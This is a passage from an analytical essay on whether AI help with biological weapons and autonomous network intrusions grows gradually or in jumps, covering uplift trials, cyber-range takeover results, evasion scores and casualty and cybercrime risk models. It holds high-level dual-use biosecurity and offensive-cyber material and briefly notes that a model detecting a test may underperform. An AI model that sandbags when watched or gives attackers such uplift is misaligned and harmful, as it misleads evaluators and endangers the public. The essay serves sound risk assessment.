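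Planning mainly takes information, which language models are good at supplying. Acquisition and delivery are largely physical problems. Enhancement and formulation depend mostly on *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgment that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Anterola and colleagues judge that AI's help with ideation has nearly reached its limit, because leading models already score near the top of the usual written tests of it. Models are still improving on tests related to enhancement, and measured help with the whole chain of steps is small and uncertain.

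This unevenness is the main argument for treating the route as all-or-nothing. If nearly everyone fails at formulation and delivery, better planning leads to hardly any more attacks. The danger would stay low until AI, or something else, made the physical stages easier.

Anterola and colleagues add a correction that makes this less reassuring. An attacker can acquire an agent in more than one way and deliver it in more than one way, so these two stages are OR-gates. Suppose an analyst gives each stage a one-in-ten chance of success, which means an attacker gets through both 1% of the time. If each stage really offers three independent routes with that same chance, an attacker who can try them all gets through each stage 27% of the time and both about 7% of the time. They leave open whether real attackers could switch routes like this, and suggest that it depends on who the attackers are.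 A well-funded team presumably has more ways around an obstacle than a lone novice.

Enhancement may not be a required step. In the paper's scenario for novices, the attacker follows published work on a known agent, and an attacker who doesn't alter the agent can skip the enhancement stage. Multiplying in a low probability for that stage would then be an example of the multiple stage fallacy.

### From knowledge tests to whole tasks

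Experts average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026. Trials in which people use the models on a whole task have given much weaker results, so access to such a model may not give a novice better than expert help.

In 2024 Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, had people play attackers and draft plans, some with a language model and some with only the internet. They found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Anthropic began running similar trials with its own models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one from 2025, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, and only some of them could use a version of Claude without safeguards.

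Anterola and colleagues list the results of Anthropic's trials with expert participants. Help from Claude Opus 4 raised scores for written laboratory procedures to 1.82 times the scores without it. Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no margins of error, so the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the fall with Opus 4.6 may both be due to chance. A model that detects that it is being tested may also give less help than it could.

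In a trial that Anthropic ran with Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a difficult but already published virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. The best procedure still had two, so nobody produced a complete one.

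A procedure with 4.3 failures passes 76% of the 18 checks, and one with 6.6 passes 63%. If failures were independent, the chance of passing all 18 would be about 0.7% and 0.03% respectively. Anthropic would have regarded an average below 1.8 failures as notable, and at 1.8 the same calculation gives 15%. Real failures are surely not independent, so these percentages are rough, but they show how a steady improvement could look sudden. If each model generation reduced the average by two or three failures, there could be almost no usable procedures for several generations and then a fair number. The number of usable procedures also depends on the reader, since a specialist could perhaps find and fix the two failures in the best one. Anthropic also stresses that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect procedure and carrying it out.

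### A trial in the laboratory

Most studies of novices stop before that gap. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of questions and computer tasks, none of which involved laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with safety training but no instruction in technique.

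The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The results for the individual steps are different. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but meets it among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%). When the researchers divided the work into 22 finer steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate at every step except the last step of DNA assembly. In a statistical model that pools all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task is about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a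 plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The two results are compatible. AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which most novices could already manage. Only 12 of the 77 people in the AI group completed the DNA task, so no more than 16% could have completed the whole sequence, however good the group became at growing cells.

The trial was also too small to show much about AI's effect on the full sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

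Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But the models dated from mid-2025, and the participants weren't very good at using them. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

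In November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a new analysis of the DNA task, using participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, so the bottleneck seemed to be a lack of manual skill. But the researchers found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong components and had then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right components in their last attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of this group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

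Much of the failure therefore came from wrong information, which the models often supplied. If all 60 people who requested any materials had worked from a sound plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think future trials could find a larger benefit.

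### The models of late 2026

The newest evidence also comes mostly from written plans. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved them meaningful time. They judged the scenarios they had developed with it largely feasible. Scientists on Anthropic's fellowship programme tried a similar exercise, and their plans were rated only marginally feasible. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

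The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that how much AI helps may depend on what the user already knows. Prior knowledge may matter less for planning alone. In a defensive exercise on crop disease, also with Mythos 5.1, graders could not reliably tell general biologists' work from specialists' work, though only five teams took part.

The two kinds of progress diverge in Anthropic's November results for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects some later model to bring a step change and doubts that this way of testing would reveal it beforehand.

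Testing of this kind is slow. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's finding depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run. The AI company Reflection used a small trial of the same sort to compare its Beam model with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Novices wrote plans without entering a laboratory, and graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable procedure would need. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but concedes that the sample was small and contained a large outlier. Those limitations better support calling the result inconclusive. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

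### Multiplying the steps into a number of deaths

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a way to estimate casualties from a model's instructions. The method divides the instructions into steps, estimates each step's chance of success, and multiplies those chances together. Each estimate is based on how often the 20 most similar entries succeeded in a record of past performance, drawn largely from benchmarks. The method then multiplies the combined chance by the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same agent.

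Kim and Potluri estimated the expected casualties from attacks using instructions from a small open model with weakened guardrails. For one biological agent, the instructions had an estimated 1.18% chance of working. At about 50 casualties per past event, that gives 0.58 expected casualties per attempt. For a chemical weapon, a 0.82% chance and an average of 2,315 casualties give about 19 expected casualties per attempt. They multiply the chemical figure by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, to reach about 568 casualties a year. This in effect assumes that everyone who committed a mass murder that year would have tried a chemical attack instead.

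The estimates of success are unreliable. Two annotators with doctorates put the chance of success for the biological agent at 16.5%, 14 times the computed figure. That gap is larger than the order of magnitude to which Kim and Potluri say the score is accurate. The method understates the chance of success by assuming that the user asks only once, with no fact-checking or follow-up questions. But it also assumes that correct information is enough to succeed, which pushes the estimate up. In the Active Site trial, some novices who had a sound plan still failed.

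The score also depends on how many steps a model divides its instructions into, because every extra step lowers the product. A model that explains the same procedure in more detail, and so helps more, can score as less dangerous. That undermines Kim and Potluri's claim that the score reliably rises and falls with the threat. They also calculate that variation of about 10% among the steps changes the result by only about 1%, but this holds only if the differences cancel out around a correct average, not if the errors all go in the same direction.

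The casualty averages probably overstate how many people a novice would kill by following the model's instructions to the end. The chemical attacks in the list killed at least 1,875 people, far more than any private group has killed with a chemical weapon, so governments probably caused most of the deaths.

Nobody can check such estimates against events. Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero, whereas analysts of cyber attacks can compare their forecasts with thousands of incidents. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

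### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The all-or-nothing argument depends on the physical stages remaining hard. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, drew on the history of state and terrorist programmes to argue that materials and published information are not enough to make a biological weapon, because the necessary know-how belongs to particular people and teams. That know-how is hard to pass on, and it can disappear when a team breaks up or when secrecy keeps its members apart.

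Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged this in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, the two found that current models could guide a user through recovering a live virus from DNA bought from commercial suppliers. If a model can explain a skill and answer questions during the work, the skill is less tacit than people had supposed. But accurate guidance does not by itself produce a weapon, and Anterola and colleagues note that none of the recent work has demonstrated the whole chain of steps.

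Part of the disagreement comes from using one term, "tacit knowledge", for very different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank these skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common faults take weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills. They cite the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things, as evidence that these basic skills can be learned.

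Those students usually have a laboratory and someone to ask, so they are weak evidence about a person working alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because of the manual skill involved, yet more than half of the novices without AI learned it. Most people failed the DNA task, but often because they had the wrong plan. But the trial does not rebut Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, which is about whole programmes. It did not test formulation or delivery, and Anterola and colleagues list no measure of what AI contributes to delivery.

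Automation could make the argument about human hands less important. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and operate the instruments. Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it, dealt with several equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no cells or animals, and Turner notes that they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work this way.

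Automation has reduced the number of steps a person must do by hand, but some remain. Anterola and colleagues think the barriers at acquisition, formulation and delivery still hold but are weakening, so they treat the reassurance as temporary. An automated laboratory could quickly change an attacker's odds by replacing the need for manual skill with a need for information, which AI already handles well. It would matter much less to an attacker who still had no way to deliver the weapon.

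### Many attackers with different skills

The trials compare average novices, but potential attackers differ enormously in ability. In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published a model of how these differences affect the total risk. Each attacker must succeed at a series of steps, and the chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power, meaning skill and resources. Power follows a power-law distribution, so there are many weak attackers and very few strong ones.

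As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 novices succeed at each step 10% of the time, 100 graduates 40% and 10 specialist teams 80%, and that each person or team tries once. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks as the number of steps in the chain falls.

| Required steps | Novices | Graduates | Specialist teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
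| 3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 6.4 | 32.4 |

Each step removed multiplies the novices' successes by ten but raises the total less than threefold, because the stronger groups were already succeeding some of the time. The likely culprit also changes, from a specialist team when there are five steps to a graduate when there are three. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their model, where a successful attacker is probably a powerful one when the chain is long, but weaker attackers become the more likely source of a success as it gets shorter.

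In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use this result to argue that AI can be dangerous without solving the whole problem. They judge that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, could make four of the seven steps in their version of the chain easier, though they admit this judgment is subjective. They cite Peppin and colleagues for the opposing view that such tools are highly capable but unlikely to add to the real-world risk.

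The answer depends on which steps AI makes easier. Sandberg and Nelson also found that the main limit on attackers is the bottleneck, but different people get stuck at different steps. A trained scientist who lacks knowledge of a neighbouring field may need only information, while a novice needs nearly everything.

The known cases of worrying use involve trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Whatever they intended, these scientists would already have had much of the laboratory skill that the beginners studied in most trials lack.

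### Attempts that partly fail

In the early 1990s the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, made biological agents and released them in and around Tokyo several times, with no known deaths. The group also made a nerve gas, which it used in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing seven people at the time. In March 1995 it released an impure batch of the gas on the Tokyo subway by a crude method, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. With a purer product and a better method of release, the subway attack would have killed many more.

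Aum's gas attack shows that a weapon can kill even when its formulation and delivery only partly succeed. Aum's biological attempts support the opposite view, since the group released its agents several times and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. They also fit Ouagrham-Gormley's account of how hard it is to turn money and qualifications into a working weapon.

The difference is partly due to how the weapons cause harm. A poison does damage roughly in proportion to how much of it reaches people, so a badly executed attack causes the same kind of harm on a smaller scale. This is also broadly true of a biological agent that does not spread from person to person, provided it works at all.

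### Where the jump lies

With a contagious agent, another jump in harm comes after the release. It depends on the reproduction number $R$, the average number of people each infected person infects. If $R$ is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and each initial case leads to an average of $1/(1-R)$ cases in total, including itself, which is 2 cases at $R = 0.5$ and 10 at $R = 0.9$. If $R$ is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing. In the simplest model, where nobody has immunity or changes their behaviour, it eventually infects about 58% of the population at $R = 1.5$ and about 80% at $R = 2$.

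This jump lies between success and damage. Once an outbreak has taken hold, the final toll depends little on how well the attacker carried out the release. An accident during production could even start an outbreak before the delivery stage. Better AI doesn't move the threshold for a known agent, because $R$ depends on the agent and on how people respond. Tools that help alter an agent could move it, so enhancement matters more for the size of a disaster than for its likelihood.

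A single attempt to make a biological weapon fails unless every step succeeds. But attackers differ and there are alternative routes, so the total risk rises more gradually as AI helps with individual steps. The evidence shows that this help has grown gradually so far as AI has become more capable, though it could jump if automation removes a bottleneck in the laboratory.

AI assistance can raise the expected harm well before it can get a novice through every stage, although the increase may not appear in casualty figures. If the chance of a catastrophic outbreak doubled from 1% to 2% a year, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 90% to 82%.

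## Do AI-run network intrusions improve gradually or all at once?

Testers can build a computer network and let an AI model attack it, but they can't safely run a whole biological attack to see whether it works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, uses simulated networks called *cyber ranges*, which a model has to work through without human help. Testers can count the steps a model completes or record only whether it takes over the whole network. The same runs may show gradual improvement on the first measure and sudden improvement on the second.

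### Steps and takeovers

The range called The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, got halfway on average. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

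| Model | Release | Average steps (of 32) | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 and the average for GPT-5.5 come from Anterola and colleagues. They give GPT-5.5 two takeovers, citing OpenAI's own report, while AISI gives it three. They also list the later Mythos Preview's six takeovers beside an average of 22 steps, which belongs to the first version. If six of ten runs had reached step 32 and the average were 22, the other four would have averaged only seven.

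From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose by five and then by six. Neither Opus model completed a takeover, while the Mythos Preview completed three. This jump is unsurprising because a takeover requires every step in the chain to succeed. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and that one failure ended a run. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would then imply a 95.3% success rate per step and a 22% chance of a takeover. The Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply a 97.6% success rate per step and a 46% chance of a takeover. Halving the failure rate at each step would therefore roughly double the number of takeovers. Both models completed fewer takeovers than this calculation predicts, perhaps through bad luck or because some of the later steps are harder.

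The runs behind these averages also differed widely. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 in total, and the three takeovers account for 96 of them. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's 16. Most of the gain in the average came from the three takeovers, so the step count and the takeover count are less independent measures of progress than they seem.

The steps are not all equally hard. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A missing skill would be a bottleneck in the strict sense, while difficulty with long plans would affect every long attack, whatever its steps.

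A stall can also leave a model's ability at later steps in the chain untested. Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

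### What ten runs can show

Ten runs for each model are too few to establish the first jump in takeovers. Suppose Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview were equally good, and the three takeovers fell at random among their 20 runs. The chance that all three would fall to Mythos Preview is

$$\frac{10}{20} \times \frac{9}{19} \times \frac{8}{18} \approx 0.105.$$

By luck alone, all three takeovers would go to Opus 4.6 as often as to the other model, so Fisher's exact test puts the chance of a split this uneven at about 21%. Researchers usually want a result below 5% before they call a difference real. The later version's six takeovers meet that standard, since luck would produce a split of 0 against 6 only about 1% of the time.

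The first Mythos Preview's higher step count suggests that it may well have been better than Opus 4.6, but the takeovers alone are not enough to show this. They are also not enough to show that the later version was better than the first, because chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 about 37% of the time. With samples this small, the disagreement over whether GPT-5.5 finished two runs or three hardly matters.

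Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model cannot do something. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten runs in about 6% of such tests. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of Opus 4.6 below 5%, but ten runs are too few to establish that. They count 15 failures for Opus 4.5, but AISI gave only five of those runs the full computing budget.

More runs would have helped. At the same success rates, 20 runs each would have given 0 takeovers against 6, a split that would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so ten more would have cost about $850.

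### The computing budget

AISI stopped each full run after 100 million tokens, so "never finished" means not finished within that limit. Extra tokens let a model retry failed steps.

A larger token budget improves results considerably. Anterola and colleagues cite a study by Folkerts and colleagues in which going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This must have been a gain in steps completed, rather than in the chance of a takeover as Anterola and colleagues describe it, because the study came out in March 2026, before any model had finished The Last Ones.

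Newer models make better use of a large token budget. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart of AISI's results in which the performance of older models such as GPT-4o levels off early, while that of the newest models climbs steeply past one million tokens. AISI expects Mythos Preview would have done even better with more than 100 million tokens.

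The token budget therefore partly determines which model appears to make the jump. A model that needs 120 million tokens to finish scores zero takeovers at 100 million, however close it came. With a different budget, the first takeover might have come from an earlier or later model. An attacker could also use more tokens than AISI did. At the same price per token, ten times the budget for Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, although no budget would help if the model met a step it could not do.

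### Zero Energy

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were fairly easy targets because their designers had planted weaknesses for the models to find. In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault.

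Luck is unlikely to explain this difference. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, there would be only about a 1% chance that the only two failures in 14 runs would both be Sol's by luck. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate on this range is at least 74%.

But the result still depends partly on the limits testers set. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed most of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed at least half, so the jump would have seemed to come one model later.

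Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't rise further, but the cost per run can still fall. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so $10,000 buys about 23 runs with the older model and 60 with the newer one. In the formula for expected harm, the lower cost appears as a larger number of attempts.

### Did capability jump too?

A sudden change in takeovers is compatible with a gradual change in skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that each test a single skill. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, and Sol scored 94%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 85%.

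These scores are averages over test tasks, not success rates for the steps of Zero Energy, but they show how much failures can compound over a long attack. A model that succeeds 94% of the time at each step completes a 32-step chain 14% of the time. At 85% per step, it completes the chain about once in 180 attempts. Sol could therefore have been good at nearly everything the attack required and still have failed regularly.

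AISI's observations suggest another explanation. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models did what AISI called "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. On a range with no planted route, finding a way through may be a required step that Sol could not do. The jump would then come from becoming able to do that step, and small gains elsewhere would not have produced it. Starting Sol just past that step would help to decide between the two explanations. If Sol then completed the rest, the step was the bottleneck.

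The evidence from April 2026 is also mixed. AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate a model's *time horizon*. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes, meaning that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI does not know whether these two results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

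The smoother measure also rose unusually fast in April, which suggests that the first takeovers on The Last Ones were partly due to a real acceleration. Two companies' models beat the trend that month, so a single lucky training run is a less likely explanation. The size of the acceleration is hard to judge because there were too few hard tasks to measure how much better Mythos Preview is than its predecessors. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all six every time.

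AISI also limited these tests to 2.5 million tokens a task, because without the limit success rates became too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. It could also distort the trend, since recent models gain more from extra tokens.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the Zero Energy results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from them. Safeguards offer less protection once similar models are free to download, because users can remove the safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this gap might change after the large improvements of April.

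The ranges also leave out the first stage of a real intrusion, which is getting into the network. Models attacking The Last Ones started with network access. In Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, though no passwords, so in effect they began with a foothold inside the company. A real attacker has to complete this first stage too. If a model got in only one time in 20 but always took over the network from there, it would succeed 5% of the time. AISI plans to test starts from outside and starts from a foothold separately.

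None of the three ranges had a security team to notice an attack and respond. Zero Energy had automated defences, while The Last Ones and Cooling Tower did not penalise models for setting off alarms. The gap between Sol and Astra might have been much smaller if models had needed to avoid detection, because Irregular found the two almost equal at evasion, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and Sol 51%. An attack that had to go unnoticed at three separate stages, with a 52% chance at each, would succeed only 14% of the time even if everything else worked. This is only a guess at the size of the effect, because Irregular's evasion tests are not the same as a live defence.

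Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A larger network offers more ways in but is harder to navigate, so size could raise or lower the odds of success. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing one range does not show the most a model can do. The results are a floor on ability, but a model could still fail against an active defence that the range did not contain.

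*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Attackers do not always need to beat a well-defended network, so a model may do real damage long before it could solve Zero Energy.

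The record of attacks does not yet show a jump. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected a rise in the coming months, because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. A month later, the NCSC responded to the latest advance with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

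Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts a related argument that sceptics made about April's models. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is fair evidence that such a model does not immediately cause a catastrophe, but weaker evidence about the longer run, because attackers need time to adopt a tool and defenders were meanwhile fixing flaws at a record rate.

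### Many small crimes

Most cybercrime does not require taking over a large network. Much of it is fraud, where harm is gradual because it adds up from many small successes. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

Anterola and colleagues estimated, for illustration, how much extra damage attackers would do each year if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They started with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this sum among ten kinds of attack, then assumed how many extra attempts AI would bring and what share would succeed. For *phishing*, in which criminals trick people into revealing their account details, they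 assumed 16 million extra attempts, a 12% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $19.2 billion. For extortion attacks that take over a large company's network, they assumed 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, or $12 billion.

The total is $67.9 billion a year, and about 73% of it comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, impersonating a boss or supplier by email, and using widely available malicious software. The estimate for a model that never finishes The Last Ones is still $49.9 billion, so in this calculation the ability to take over a network autonomously adds about a third to the harm.

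Anterola and colleagues assumed the inputs, choosing figures for the ten kinds of attack that would add up to $500 billion. They acknowledge that the dominance of low-skill attacks is a modelling choice, not an independent finding. The 73% figure therefore illustrates how small crimes can outweigh large ones, but it isn't evidence that they do.

The low-skill share also depends heavily on the assumptions. The estimate excludes AI's help to defenders, which Anterola and colleagues think is most advanced against these common attacks. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added low-skill harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and the low-skill share to about 40%. The number of attempts matters even more. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases attacks on large companies by 10%, but they point out that models working on their own could launch far more attacks than the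 number of human attackers would suggest. If AI doubled the number of attacks on large companies, the added harm from them would rise from $18 billion to $180 billion, and the low-skill share would fall to about 22%.

The estimate also treats attacks on large companies as all-or-nothing. Anterola and colleagues use the takeover rate on The Last Ones as the success rate of AI-assisted attacks on these companies. A model with no takeovers therefore adds no harm of this kind in the estimate, even if it completes half of the steps and a skilled criminal could do the rest. They also hold the low-skill harm fixed as the takeover rate changes, although a better model would presumably write better phishing messages too. They therefore attribute the whole difference in harm between weaker and stronger models to takeovers, which probably makes the increase look more sudden than it would be.

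Even so, a jump in takeovers need not cause a single disaster, because the total harm from 5,000 extra attempts changes smoothly with the success rate. Any sudden rise in harm would come from a rapid change in that rate. On The Last Ones, it rose from 0 in 10 to 3 in 10 between models released two months apart.

### When an attack partly succeeds

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a more detailed set of risk models from the research organisation SaferAI. Each of the nine models covers a different kind of attack and estimates yearly losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assigned a probability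 to each stage. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges that experts considered plausible, which produced a spread of possible yearly losses.

The AI of 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine models. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. These results do not support the idea that AI mainly helps beginners, but they do not contradict Anterola and colleagues' 73% either, because small crimes can make up most of the total even if AI helps every kind of attacker equally.

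Because the models count each stage as passed or failed, an intruder who fails at the last stage counts the same as one who fails at the first. This can leave out a lot of damage. Suppose 1,000 attackers each try once. A hundred complete the attack and do $1 million of damage each, and another 300 get far enough to cost their victims $100,000 each in repairs and lost work. The real damage is $130 million, but a pass-or-fail model includes only $100 million. If better AI then doubles the number who get partway but not the number who finish, the real damage rises to $160 million and the model's figure stays the same. If a further improvement helped the partly successful attackers finish, the model would show a sudden rise, although the harm had already been growing.

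AISI's step counts supply some of the information these models lack, because they record how far each failed attempt got. To estimate damage from the counts, analysts would also need to know what an intruder could already steal or break at each point. The potential damage need not rise evenly with the number of steps. An intruder halfway through The Last Ones might have found nothing worth taking, or might already have reached the company's most valuable data.

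## Does damage from attacks on infrastructure grow steadily or jump?

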